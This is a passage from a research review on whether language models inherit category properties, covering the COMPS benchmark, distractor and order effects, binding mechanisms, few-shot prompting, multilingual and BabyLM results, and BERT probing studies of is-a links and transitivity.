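which gives x ≈ 82. The table does the same for the other sets. The estimated rows are arithmetic on published averages, and Misra and colleagues do not state these figures themselves. The calculation treats the 22 models as if they were one, so the true values could differ somewhat.

| | One invented animal | Distractor first | Distractor in between |
|---|---|---|---|
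| Accuracy where the base answer was right (estimated) | 82% | 61% | 49% |
| Accuracy where the base answer was wrong (reported) | 41.3% | 55.6% | 42.8% |
| Difference | 41 points | 5 points | 7 points |
| Self-consistency on all items (estimated) | 75% | 56% | 52% |

Without a distractor, accuracy depended heavily on base knowledge. The models usually repeated their correct answers about the real animal for the invented one, and on most items they repeated their mistakes too. With a distractor, it hardly mattered whether a model had been right about robins and penguins. Even when it had been right, its accuracy was only about 61% or 49%, so gaps in knowledge cannot be the main reason for the failure. Pandia and Ettinger's results support this conclusion, because their models had answered every item correctly before the distractor was added.

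Moving the distractor also has about the same effect in both groups of items, lowering accuracy by roughly 12 points where the base answer was right and 13 where it was wrong. One would expect this if recency affected the answers regardless of what the model knew. Averaged over the two orders, accuracy is about 55% on the items with a right base answer and 49% on those with a wrong one.

The successes without a distractor are less clearly spurious. About 14% of all items went from a wrong base answer to a right one about the wug (0.329 × 0.413), while about 12% went the other way. These similar shares could mean that many of the items were close enough for a slight change of context to change the answer. Some base answers may also have been wrong only because the short sentence was a poor test of the model's knowledge. Accuracy doesn't measure the margin by which an answer was right or wrong,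 so the averages can't settle which explanation is correct.

### Different nonce words and wording

The word "wug" is not entirely new to language models, because the psychologist Jean Berko used it in a 1958 study of how children learn English. Pictures usually show the wug as a bird, and a model that had learned this might be less likely to treat a wug as a horse.

To guard against such bias, Misra and colleagues used four invented words ("wug", "dax", "blicket" and "fep") equally often, and repeated the tests with four random ones, including "ruhisin" and "kifosa". They also reworded the opening sentence as "A wug is a type of robin". The table shows how often a model preferred the same answer after each change.

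| Items | Different nonce words | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| One invented animal | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Distractor first | 73.9% | 88.5% |
| Distractor in between | 73.0% | 88.0% |
| Overall | 80.0% | 90.0% |

The averages support their claim that the choice of words does not explain the general pattern. GPT-J, for example, stayed well below chance with the random words. (Two smaller EleutherAI models did improve with a distractor in between, but only to around chance.)

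However, 80% agreement is less reassuring given that random choices would agree half the time. With a distractor, changing only the invented words changed more than a quarter of the preferences. The two texts in a distractor pair differ only in the invented word, so a bias towards "wug" over "dax" may be enough to decide between them. With a single invented animal, the same word appears in both texts, so a bias towards it makes little difference. Misra and colleagues used every ordered pair of words, which should cancel most such biases in the average, but a model's answer to any one distractor item is still weak evidence of what it has inferred.

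### How models connect words in a text

Researchers call keeping track of which thing goes with which "binding". Some have looked inside models to see how the models do it, and their findings may help explain the order effect.

The closest comparison is the main task in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023). The model reads that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and is then asked which city Bob lives in. It has to take the link between Bob and Thailand from the text and supply Bangkok from its own knowledge. An item about a wug and a dax has the same structure.

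They propose that the model marks each pair with a binding ID, a pattern added to its internal representations of both "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer a question about Bob, it finds the country with the same mark. They tested this on LLaMA-30b by swapping the marks of the two countries and changing nothing else. If the model relies on the marks, it should then place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

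After the swap, accuracy on the original text fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the people's marks had the same effect, while swapping both sets restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random changes of the same size made almost no difference. The method also worked when answering required a further step, such as inferring someone's favourite colour from the city they lived in, although accuracy there was lower to begin with.

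Later work suggests that the marks largely record order of mention. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports that part of a model's internal activity encodes whether an item came first, second or third, and that changing this part changes which items the model connects. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes similar ordering marks, which a model uses to look up information about characters in a story.

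The models in COMPS probably did not lose track of the order, since there were only two invented animals. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that retrieval by position works well at the beginning and end of a list, which are the only positions two animals can occupy. It becomes unreliable in the middle, where it accounted for only about 20% of one model's behaviour on lists of 20 groups.

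A bias that Feng and Steinhardt noticed is a more promising lead. When they moved a country to a later position, the model gave its capital a higher probability, whichever person they asked about. GPT-J's scores for "has hooves" show something similar in an example where a fep is a horse and a wug is a dog.

| Order | Score after "a fep" (the horse) | Score after "a wug" (the dog) |
|---|---|---|
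| Dog first, then horse | −2.919 | −2.895 |
| Horse first, then dog | −3.616 | −3.092 |

Both scores are higher when the horse comes second, by about 0.45 on average. But COMPS compares the two scores within a row, so a bias that raises both equally cannot change the result or explain the order effect by itself.

The gap within each row is the important figure. GPT-J gets the item wrong in both orders, but by only 0.02 when the horse is more recent and by 0.52 when the dog is. On average, "wug" leads by 0.27, and the gap shifts by 0.25 toward whichever invented word is more recent. The lead could reflect a failure to bind the words or just a bias toward "wug", and we can't tell which from a single example.

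Such a bonus could arise in at least two ways. First, the model may generally give more weight to recent words. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports biases towards the beginning and end of short texts in four autoregressive models. The biases persisted when the words were scrambled, which suggests that they come from the model and not from the meaning of the text.

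The other possibility is that the model follows a pattern in ordinary writing, where "therefore" often introduces a conclusion from the sentence just before it. After "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. Therefore, a dax", a reader might expect a property of the dax. If the text ended with "a wug" instead, it could easily continue "is not a dax", which would leave less probability for any property. If so, the model might score "can fly" higher for the dax than for the wug without associating flight with the dax in particular.

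If this second explanation is right, the result is partly an artefact of the scoring. Feng and Steinhardt deal with a comparable problem by subtracting each answer's median score before comparing answers. For COMPS, a tester could subtract the average score that property phrases receive after each invented word in that position. If the models then did much better, their original failure would reflect their next-word predictions more than their inferences.

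Some models in COMPS may also not have had the mechanism that Feng and Steinhardt describe. Feng and Steinhardt's interventions worked better in larger models, and LLaMA-30b is about five times the size of GPT-J. They also gave the model instructions and a direct question, whereas COMPS uses bare statements.

### Two objections to the conclusion

Misra and colleagues conclude that these models probably rely on superficial cues and do not robustly reason about the properties of concepts. They acknowledge two limitations that could weaken this conclusion.

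One objection to the COMPS results is that the models were tested zero-shot, without examples or instructions, so the results may underestimate them. The objection still matters because, according to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), COMPS is among the zero-shot tests in the official 2026 evaluation for the BabyLM Challenge, a competition for models trained on limited amounts of text.

The objection has some force. Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, found that examples can improve performance on the distractor items considerably, so failing without examples doesn't show that a model can't make the inference. But the lack of examples can hardly be the whole explanation. Models did fairly well in the same format with one invented animal, and did worse when a distractor was added. A model that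 simply didn't understand the task also wouldn't be expected to fall as far below chance as GPT-J did. The 2024 study included eight models without instruction training: GPT-2 XL, which was also among the original 22, and seven newer ones such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2. These eight still averaged about 50% over the two orders when they saw no examples.

The other limitation is that nobody tested people on the items. Pandia and Ettinger point out that irrelevant material also interferes with human reading, particularly when it resembles the relevant material. In experiments by Murphy and colleagues, people who had memorised sentences about invented categories got only about two thirds of the inferences right. It would be unfair to assume that people would score 100% on COMPS, especially since the property lists are incomplete and some of the properties are obscure.

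A human baseline would help show how good a score of 59% is, but it seems less important for the order effect. Someone who can see all three sentences might make a careless mistake, but it would be surprising if they gave the robin's properties to the penguin three times out of four, as GPT-J did when the penguin came last. Misra and colleagues also argue that a model should apply what it has learned about familiar concepts to new ones, whether or not people do. Self-consistency tests this fairly because it compares each model only with itself. By the estimates above, self-consistency fell from about 75% to little more than chance when a distractor was present.

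## What examples, instructions and newer models change

The original COMPS study gave models only bare sentences, with nothing to indicate that a property should follow "therefore". When a distractor lowered their performance to chance or below, the models may have been unable to make the inference, or the prompt (the text a model receives before the part it has to predict) may have been unhelpful. In 2024, Misra and colleagues tried to find out which by adding solved examples, instructions or both to the distractor items.

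### Examples that fit two rules

The study covered 12 open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Eight were trained only to predict the next word: GPT-2 XL, OPT, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, OLMo and Gemma 2. The other four were versions of Llama 3, Mistral, OLMo and Gemma 2 that were further trained to follow requests (instruction tuning). Each prompt contained zero to six solved items before the one the model had to answer.

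Solved examples can reveal more than what the task is, so Misra and colleagues reserved 50 animals and their properties for the examples and used different ones in the tests. The examples also had their own invented words, such as "zup" and "glorp", while the tests always used "gek" and "wif", balanced so that a model that always favoured one word would score 50%. The researchers used ten different sets of six examples to reduce the influence of a lucky choice, and kept the same 256 test pairs throughout.

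The examples deliberately contained one clue to the answer, the order in which the animals were introduced. In some prompts, the right answer was always the animal introduced first, and in others it was always the one introduced last. If the first animal is right in all six examples, a model could infer that it should work out which animal has the property or that it should just pick the first one, since both rules fit the examples equally well.

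Reversing the order in the test distinguishes a model that picks by position from one that uses inheritance. Suppose the first animal was the correct answer in every example, and the test then introduces a gek as a gorilla and a wif as a beaver. If the property is a flat tail, a model that picks by position chooses the gek, and one that uses inheritance chooses the wif. The table shows the accuracy a model would have if it used only one of these strategies and knew the properties of the real animals.

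| Strategy | Examples: first right. Test: first right | Examples: first right. Test: last right | Examples: last right. Test: first right | Examples: last right. Test: last right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the property from the known animal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copy the position from the examples | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Always pick the first animal | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Guess | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

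Averaging over both kinds of examples would hide a fixed preference for the first animal, so detecting one requires all four columns. A model with that preference would score 50% on the tests that match the examples and 50% on those that don't, the same as if it were guessing.

### Scoring a property and asking a question

Each item comes in two formats. The original scores "has a flat tail" after each invented name. The new one, COMPS-QA, keeps the two opening sentences, then asks "Which one of them has a flat tail?" and compares the probabilities of "gek" and "wif" as the answer.

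Without examples, the eight models that had no instruction tuning were at chance on average in both the original and new formats, with or without an instruction. In the original format, their accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples, and reached about the level of their base knowledge when they also had an instruction. Llama 2 13B and OLMo sometimes favoured a position when they had examples but no instruction.

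In the question format, by contrast, GPT-2 XL, OPT, the smaller Llama 2 and OLMo did much better when the test followed the order of the examples than when it reversed that order, and they sometimes scored below chance on the reversed tests. Misra and colleagues had predicted that position would matter more in the question format, and they count about 11 of 16 cases (eight models, each tested with and without instructions) that fit. In nine of these, relying on position badly hurt accuracy. Mistral and Gemma 2 occasionally showed signs of relying on position too, but their accuracy stayed above chance and close to their base knowledge.

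Their explanation is that the answer to the question is one of the two invented names, so a rule about the position of names is enough to produce an answer. In the original format, the name is already in the text and the model has to predict a property. The examples may well have made the first name more likely after "Therefore, a", but this doesn't directly affect the score, which leaves out the probability of the name. The original format therefore partly prevents models from using the shortcut, so their good results in it do not show that they would avoid the shortcut where it was available.

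The two formats also require the model to connect the same facts in different directions. In the original format, it goes from the gek to the beaver and then to the flat tail. In the question format, it has to start from the flat tail, identify the beaver and find the name that goes with it. Some models may be worse at working in this direction, whatever the examples look like. The 2024 study did not include a set of examples in which the first animal was correct half the time. Such a set would help distinguish these explanations, because no simple position rule would fit it.

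### Ability or prompting

The results in the original format are strong evidence that these models could make the inference. The examples contain no information about the test animals, so the models must have learned in training that beavers have flat tails. They must also have distinguished the gek from the wif. The examples seem to have made the models use knowledge and skills they mostly already had. This fits the idea that the models store knowledge well but use it unreliably in context.

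It is less clear how the examples helped. They may have shown the models that a property comes after "therefore", rather than a phrase such as "is not a dax". But some of the instructions explained this too, and on their own they made no difference. This isn't strong evidence against the idea, because models without instruction tuning often make poor use of instructions. (There were four instructions, one of which asked the model to help visiting aliens learn about Earth's animals. Misra and colleagues report the results for whichever worked best on average for each model, which makes the failure of instructions alone more striking.)

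The comparison with base knowledge is also limited because the models answered the direct statements without examples, and examples might have raised those scores too. Equal average scores do not show that a model based its answers about the invented animals on its own beliefs. A model that got 70% right on both the direct statements and the invented animals could have given matching answers on every item or on as few as 40% of them. Measuring self-consistency, or how often the two answers match, would settle this, but the study reports only accuracy.

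The failures in the question format are weaker evidence of inability than they seem. A model that copies the position from the examples is following a rule that fits all of them, even if it is not the intended rule. An instruction to answer a question about the animals should make the intended rule clearer, but at least three of the 11 cases must have included an instruction, since only eight of the 16 did not. The contrast between the formats therefore shows that success in one does not reliably carry over to the other. It leaves open whether models that fail on the question can make the inference, and how any of the models arrived at their answers.

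### Instruction tuning and a fixed preference

The four instruction-tuned models did better. Misra and colleagues describe them as consistently above chance in both formats, although several were near chance without examples. Only Gemma 2's accuracy stayed almost the same however many examples it was given.

The breakdown of OLMo's results shows why the average is not enough. In the question format, the instruction-tuned version preferred the first animal even when the last one had been right in every example. The version without instruction tuning had tended to copy the position from the examples, so tuning seems to have partly replaced one shortcut with another here. The preference for the first animal is also the opposite of the recency effect in the original study, so position apparently affects models in different ways.

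### The same concepts in 17 languages

XCOMPS (He et al., 2025) extends the direct statements of COMPS to 17 languages, including Arabic, Catalan, Vietnamese and Chinese. It has no invented animals, so it measures the knowledge that inheritance starts from rather than inheritance itself.

*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) had already introduced versions in German and Chinese. For XCOMPS, language experts translated the concepts and properties into these two languages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o translated them into the other 15. The German and Chinese translations helped clarify ambiguous English words, such as "bat", which here meant the sports equipment rather than the animal. Human reviewers corrected the translations, and GPT-4o then assembled the sentences.

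He and colleagues tested one model, Llama 3.1 8B with instruction tuning, in three ways:

- **Prompting:** the model sees both sentences and a question about the property, and the test compares the probabilities of the two concepts as answers.
- **Direct measurement:** the test compares the probabilities of the two sentences, without a question.
- **Probing:** a small classifier learns to tell correct sentences from incorrect ones using the model's internal activity at the last token. This happens separately for each layer, and the best layer supplies the score.

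They regard prompting as a measure of performance and probing as a measure of underlying competence, with direct measurement in between. The direct and probing results correlated strongly, so the direct scores are less likely to merely reflect how the test extracts the model's knowledge, although correlated measures can still differ in level.

The model did relatively well in English and worse in languages with less training text, especially Hungarian and Catalan. All the high scores came from random contrasts, such as a toaster and a wren for "is used for heating food". Accuracy fell when the contrast was more similar to the toaster, such as a coffee maker or a refrigerator, as it had in the English tests of older models.

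He and colleagues also report that scores fell as word forms became more complex, from analytic languages, where words change little, to agglutinative ones, which build words from strings of endings. This finding needs caution because the analytic group consists only of Vietnamese and Chinese, and Chinese text is plentiful. Assembling sentences from separately translated parts is also riskier in a language with many endings. The published Hungarian example lacks the ending that should mark "toaster" as the object of the verb. Both sentences in the pair have this error, so it favours neither, but it may make the comparison less reliable.

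The scoring could add to the differences. The direct measure appears to use the probability of the whole sentence, including the concept, whereas COMPS leaves out the concept's probability so that common words have no advantage. Including the concept could distort the results more in languages where the model splits many words into several tokens than in English.

The concepts and properties are the same in every language, so a model that stored each fact once and could retrieve it equally well from any language should do about equally well in all of them. Llama 3.1 did better in some languages than in others. If these differences are real, they suggest that the model either stores the facts separately for different languages or has trouble retrieving shared facts in some of them, but, as with categories and their members, the test cannot show which.

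### Small models in the BabyLM Challenge

Most of the recent scores on the invented animals come from the BabyLM Challenge, whose entrants train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in the smaller track. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists COMPS as one of three hidden tasks in 2025. The organisers released it only two weeks before the deadline so that entrants could not tailor their models to it.

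The scores were modest. In *Masked Diffusion Language Models with Frequency-Informed Training*, Kosmopoulou, Georgiou and colleagues (2025) report 56.4% for their entry, which won an award for its results on language tasks. The organisers' reference model with the highest overall average scored 59.7%.

These figures combine items with and without inheritance, so they are hard to compare with the earlier results. *Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) gives a clue to how the combination works. Bylinina trained small masked models on about 10 million words of text. In some of them, words that label parts of pictures began training with vectors computed from those pictures. She compared nine such models, which differed in vocabulary and image system, with models that started from random vectors.

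| COMPS items | Average gain from pictures, in points | Models that gained |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statements | 1.37 | 9 of 9 |
| One invented animal | 3.65 | 9 of 9 |
| Distractor first | 0.15 | 4 of 9 |
| Distractor in between | 0.04 | 4 of 9 |

Bylinina reports an overall gain of 1.30 points, which is the plain average of the four rows, so the distractor items appear to make up half of the combined score. If the 2025 evaluation used the same average and the models scored about 50% on the distractor items, the best baseline would have averaged about 69% on the two sets without a distractor ((4 × 59.7 − 2 × 50) / 2 ≈ 69), and the entry by Kosmopoulou and colleagues about 63%. This breakdown is only a guess, but it shows how a model could do quite well on items without a distractor and still get a mediocre total.

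The pictures seem to have improved what the models knew about the animals, and the improvement carried over to a single invented animal. It made no difference when there was a second invented animal. Knowing more about beavers doesn't help much if a model can't tell which of the two is the beaver. The older models showed much the same pattern of results.

Examples are unlikely to help BabyLM models as much as they helped the larger ones. Some of the challenge's tasks train a model further before testing it. Charpentier and colleagues considered replacing this training with prompts that contain no solved examples, but concluded that the permitted amount of training text was too small for models to learn reliably from a prompt. They cite evidence that the internal mechanism this requires develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A weak distractor score therefore means something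 different for a BabyLM model than for Llama 3, which can learn from examples even when the test provides none.

### Models that reason before answering

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published COMPS score for a current frontier model, or for any model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. One obstacle may be that the original scoring method needs the probability of a chosen phrase after a chosen text, which many commercial services do not supply. The question format avoids this problem because it needs only an answer. The 12 models in the 2024 study are small and old by current standards, and their difficulties with position may not apply to today's best models.

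The closest evidence comes from a different test, *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025), which gave 17 open models sentences that link pairs of invented things with words like "because", "although" and "such as". For instance, a model should conclude from "feps such as blickets" that blickets are feps. In COMPS the text states this kind of membership link outright, whereas here the model has to infer it. In another type of item, someone prefers wugs to daxes because she loves leafy vegetables, and the model should conclude that wugs are leafy vegetables.

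Models with additional training in reasoning did best on every type of connecting word. Size and ordinary instruction tuning had no clear effect, whereas tuning helped in the 2024 study. All the models performed at about chance on "although" and similar words, which signal that something holds despite what one would expect. Accuracy rose when Brubaker and colleagues replaced the invented things with real ones, so the models were still relying partly on what they already knew. The results make it plausible that reasoning models would do better on COMPS too, but understanding "although" is a separate skill from inheriting a property.

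*DERELAB* (2026) comes closer to the full inference. It builds whole hierarchies from invented words and attaches a property to the most general one, so that everything below should inherit it. A later statement can block the property for one branch, and another can restore it for something more specific within that branch. COMPS has only one level and states no exceptions in the text. But DERELAB's text supplies every fact a model needs, so it tests reasoning over a hierarchy and reveals little about the categories a model has learned in training.

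Written reasoning would also change what a good COMPS score means. A model that writes "a gek is a beaver, and beavers have flat tails" before choosing an answer has shown that it can retrieve both premises and combine them in writing. A tester would have to compare the model's answers with and without written reasoning to find out whether it needs that step to apply its knowledge of beavers to the gek.

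## Whether models apply the membership link consistently

COMPS includes the membership link in its text, but a model told only that birds have a certain hormone must link robins to birds itself. If it favours "bird" after "A robin is a" but not after "Robins are", it cannot reliably apply properties of birds to robins. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) therefore treats knowledge of membership links as the most critical precondition for its experiments and tests it separately.

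A model that reliably links a member to its category can still fail to apply the category's properties to that member. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites a question-answering model that answered that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but also that a sparrow does not have feet.

Most of the research on the link itself concerns BERT, which dates from 2018, so the results mainly describe early models.

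### From "a robin is a" to "robins are"

Allyson Ettinger (2020) reported that BERT was very good at completing sentences such as "A robin is a ___", but her test had only 18 such items. Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) expanded the test to 576 items in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* and asked whether BERT could also complete the plural, "Robins are ___".

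The new items came from WordNet and used only nouns with a single sense. Each noun belonged to one of nine categories: bird, insect, fish, vehicle, tool, building, tree, flower or vegetable. The main score compares the probabilities of only these nine words, singular or plural as needed, and counts an item as correct if the right category has the highest. To measure consistency, Ravichander and colleagues counted the nouns for which BERT was right in both the singular and the plural. This is stricter than self-consistency, because the same wrong answer in both forms does not count.

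| Method | Singular | Plural | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.5% | 44.1% | 36.6% |
| BERT, given only the noun and a blank | 30.6% | 39.8% | 20.7% |
| Nearest category by word2vec | 60.6% | 54.7% | 43.8% |
| Always the most common category | 22.9% | 22.9% | 22.9% |

On Ettinger's 18 items, BERT scored 100% in the singular and 78% in the plural. On the larger set, it was right in both forms for 37% of the nouns, only in the singular for 31%, only in the plural for 7% and in neither for 25%. When it was right in the singular, it was also right in the plural only about 54% of the time (36.6 / 67.5). BERT made mistakes even on common words, and its preferred completions included "cars are trees" and "aircraft are fish".

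The second row of the table helps explain the drop. Adding "A … is a" to the bare noun raised BERT's score by 37 points, but adding "are" to the plural raised it by only 4, so the plural sentence seems to have done little to prompt BERT for a category.

A good score on this test would not prove that a model uses a membership link, because similarity alone can produce consistent answers. Word2vec was more consistent than BERT, even though it doesn't represent "is a". It gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it, and the method here picks the category whose vector is closest to the noun's.

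In a further test, BERT had to give the category of a noun removed from a sentence, such as "robin" in "A ___ perches in its nest". It got 74% of these right. But because the sentence no longer contains "robin", BERT cannot be following a link from robin to bird. The result shows only that it can identify what sort of thing perches in a nest.

### What correct retrieval proves

Ravichander and colleagues distinguish two reasons for testing a model's knowledge. A tester who wants to extract facts from the model needs only one wording that works, but a tester who wants to credit it with the concept of a bird should expect its success to carry over to other wordings and new words. In their view, a correct completion may mean only that the tester chose a sentence pattern the model had often seen.

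They cite two results as evidence that BERT relied on such patterns. When Wikipedia contained the noun and its category in the form "[noun] is a [category]", BERT got 78% right, compared with 67.5% overall. It also did better on frequent nouns. Neither result isolates memorisation, though, because the pairs that Wikipedia states this way may also be more familiar, and a model would learn familiar pairs better anyway.

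They also trained a classifier to decide from BERT's internal representations of two words whether one was the category of the other. It was right 92.8% of the time on new members of categories it had seen in training. Its accuracy fell to 58.5% when the categories were new as well, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier had probably learned to recognize members of particular categories rather than a general relation between members and categories.

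This supports their main point that a model can retrieve a correct answer without systematic knowledge. However, BERT's performance varies a great deal with the prompt, so a failure with one wording is no more conclusive than a success.

### How much the wording matters

Hanna and Mareček (2021), in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, tested BERT on 863 familiar words from 25 categories. BERT could answer with any single token in its vocabulary, and an answer counted as correct if it was the expected category. The table shows some of their prompts, using apples as the example. Because BERT often just repeated the word ("an apple is an apple"), such answers are skipped in the last column and BERT's next choice is used instead.

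| Prompt | Correct | Correct, ignoring repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| An apple is a type of ___. | 16.2% | 31.4% |
| An apple is a ___. | 30.3% | 38.7% |
| My favorite ___ is an apple. | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| a ___, such as an apple | 48.3% | 50.3% |
| An apple is a ___. So is a pear. | 51.7% | 57.4% |

The wording "is a type of" did worst, even though it was the most explicit of the wordings about categories. For "mauve", it produced "wine", "coffee" and "grape", which may be mauve but are not categories of colour. Hanna and Mareček suggest that this is because the phrase is less common in the training text.

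The researchers got the top score of 57.4% by choosing the second word from the same category as the first, which requires knowing the category. When they instead used the nearest word by vector similarity, the score fell to 47.2%.

Hanna and Mareček examined 100 of BERT's answers to the "such as" prompt that had been marked wrong and found that 35 were acceptable, for example "felony" for "embezzlement". Correcting for this would raise the score from 48% to about 66%. But the same prompt often produced "few" for cities, presumably from phrases like "except for a few, such as Minneapolis". Some of BERT's correct answers may also have come from completing common phrases. Hanna and Mareček conclude that BERT has some knowledge of membership links, but that prompts cannot distinguish understanding from memorised pairs.

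### Missing knowledge or sensitivity to form

The plural test may underestimate what BERT had learned. "Robins are" can easily continue with an adjective such as "common", so the nine category words may all be unlikely, and small biases can then decide which ranks highest. The printed errors are consistent with this, since "trees" and "fish" recur as wrong answers and the right category came second for robins, cars and bumblebees.

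This test compares different phrases, whereas COMPS compares the same one, so BERT can fail on cars if it tends to score "trees" highly whatever the subject. As with the distractor items, subtracting average scores would reduce this bias. Here, the average would be taken for each category word.

The singular test may also be too easy. One printed item is "A bumblebee is an ___", and "insect" is the only one of the nine categories that begins with a vowel. The article gives the answer away, and the plural has no such clue. The gap between the two forms therefore probably exaggerates how much knowledge BERT fails to carry over. (Plurals cause technical trouble too. Hanna and Mareček did not use them because many plural category words split into several tokens, which a single blank cannot hold.)

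Missing knowledge is a more natural explanation for the 25% of nouns that BERT got wrong in both forms. For the 31% it got right only in the singular, BERT might have learned the link but failed to use it in the plural, or it might have memorised sentences like "a robin is a bird" as strings of words without learning anything more general.

A failure on the plural alone seems better evidence of sensitivity to form than of missing knowledge. Asking about each member in many wordings would test this better. Failures on most members in one kind of sentence would suggest sensitivity to form, while repeated failures on the same member, such as BERT getting penknives wrong in every wording, would suggest missing knowledge.

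Sensitivity to wording is a serious weakness for property inheritance. People often state general facts in the plural ("birds have hollow bones") and ask about a member in the singular. If a model linked members to their category only in some wordings, it would apply such facts to them only some of the time, even if it had stored everything it needed.

### Following two links in a row

Membership is transitive, so if A is a B and B is a C, then A is a C. Inheritance over more than one level, as in Collins and Quillian's hierarchy, depends on this.

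Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, built their test from WordNet. They started with a word sense at the bottom of the hierarchy, traced its path to the top and picked three senses along the way, each with an example sentence. One such triple is humanoid, automaton and artifact:

1. A humanoid is an automaton.
2. An automaton is an artifact.
3. So a humanoid is an artifact.

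They tested BERT's word representations rather than putting these sentences to it. They took the representation of each word in its example sentence and joined the two representations for each pair. A nearest-neighbour classifier then gave every test pair the label of the most similar training pair. The classifier violates transitivity if it accepts the humanoid–automaton and automaton–artifact pairs but rejects humanoid–artifact.

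The test set had 666 triples and an equal number of true and false pairs. The classifier labelled 72.6% of all pairs correctly, but only 65.2% of the true ones. When it accepted both premises, it rejected the conclusion 17.6% of the time. Lin and Ng take this as evidence that BERT does not make logically consistent predictions.

The figure is not clear evidence either way. The classifier accepted 66.2% of the conclusions overall, so accepting the premises made a difference. But the humanoid–artifact pair shares its first word with one premise and its second with the other, and the classifier measures similarity by adding up the squared differences for each word separately. If "humanoid" resembles the members in the classifier's training pairs and "artifact" resembles the categories, the classifier is likely to accept the conclusion without any reasoning.

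Very general words such as "artifact" were probably a further clue to which pairs were true. Lin and Ng formed false pairs from two different paths and discarded any in which one sense lay above the other. More general senses lie on more paths, so this rule would tend to remove general categories from the false pairs but not from the true ones.

### How classifiers can inflate the result

Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, raise another objection to this method. Lin and Ng's training data contained indirect pairs such as humanoid–artifact alongside direct ones. A classifier trained on both can learn about transitivity from its training examples, regardless of what the language model has learned. Overlapping vocabulary can also inflate scores, as the drop from 92.8% to 58.5% showed.

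Their own study uses stricter controls. The classifier trains only on direct pairs, no word appears in both training and testing, and the two words of a pair always come from different sentences. They also train a classifier on random vectors, which contain no information about meaning, and subtract its score. The table shows the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, the best of their three language models at recognising membership. The random scores are calculated as the difference between the two published figures.

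| Task | LLaMA's representations | Random vectors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a direct link (F1) | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Get the direction right in both orders (share of pairs) | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Recognise an indirect link (F1) | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Random vectors alone achieved most of the score for indirect links. Without that control, the score of 0.55 would make performance look better on indirect links than on direct ones. The controlled score also declined as the number of steps between the two words grew, and fell below zero at nine steps.

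Direction matters for inheritance because all robins are birds but not all birds are robins. Cao and colleagues counted a pair such as "robin" and "bird" as correct only if the classifier identified "bird" as the more general word in one order and "robin" as the more specific word in the reverse order. It did so for only a quarter of the pairs.

LLaMA may still have the links despite these low scores, because the classifier can detect only fairly simple patterns and the main results use only the model's last layer. Cao and colleagues also point out that a classifier may find information the model does not use, and that a model may do well on a task even where a classifier finds little.

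Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, obtained a more favourable result for Llama 3.1 8B. Choosing among five options, their classifier recognised 75% of the pairs in which the second word was the more general one. Their training and test words also did not overlap. However, they placed both words in one sentence, such as "Consider A and B together", so the model could relate the words as it processed them, whereas Cao and colleagues had to compare representations from separate sentences. This may partly explain the difference, but the studies also used different scores and layers.

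### Invented members and remembered links

Invented members can help to separate memory of a link from reasoning with it. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Do PLMs Know and Understand Ontological Knowledge?*, did this with categories from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia. They first tested whether BERT and RoBERTa remembered that, for example, a person is an animal. Then they gave the models items like this one, where X stands for an invented word:

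X is a person. Person is an animal. Therefore, X is a particular ___.

For BERT and RoBERTa, the invented word was a newly created vector with no particular meaning, which rules out associations with its spelling. Each premise could be stated, remembered or absent. A premise counted as remembered if the text left it out but it had ranked in the better half of items on the model's memory test, so the models may not have known every premise counted as remembered.

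Results on the memory test again depended on the form of the question. With ordinary wording, one version of BERT ranked a correct category first for 15% of the items. When the researchers replaced the wording with three vectors trained on ten examples, the figure rose to 38%.

In the reasoning test, the models ranked the right answer higher when they remembered the premises than when the premises were absent, so they could evidently make some use of links that the text did not state. Stating that a person is an animal helped much more, but it also put the answer, "animal", into the text. Wu and colleagues are therefore unsure whether the improvement came from reasoning or from the repeated word. The models also had more trouble when the conclusion paraphrased a premise, though this result comes from items about relations such as belonging to a sports team.

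ChatGPT came out during the study, and Wu and colleagues added a smaller test of it with 20 answer options. They always stated what X was and varied only the link between the two categories.

| Link between the categories | X is an individual (X is a person) | X is itself a category (X is a kind of person) |
|---|---|---|
| Not remembered | 19.0% | 20.8% |
| Remembered | 91.9% | 92.4% |
| Stated | 97.4% | 97.0% |

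This result is far better than the BERT studies would suggest. When ChatGPT got the link right, it nearly always applied it to the invented member, and the second column tests transitivity using the model's actual answers. However, the 19 wrong options were random, and the COMPS results show that similar alternatives can be much harder. ChatGPT also had to infer another category, not a property such as having lungs.

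### Consistency in newer models

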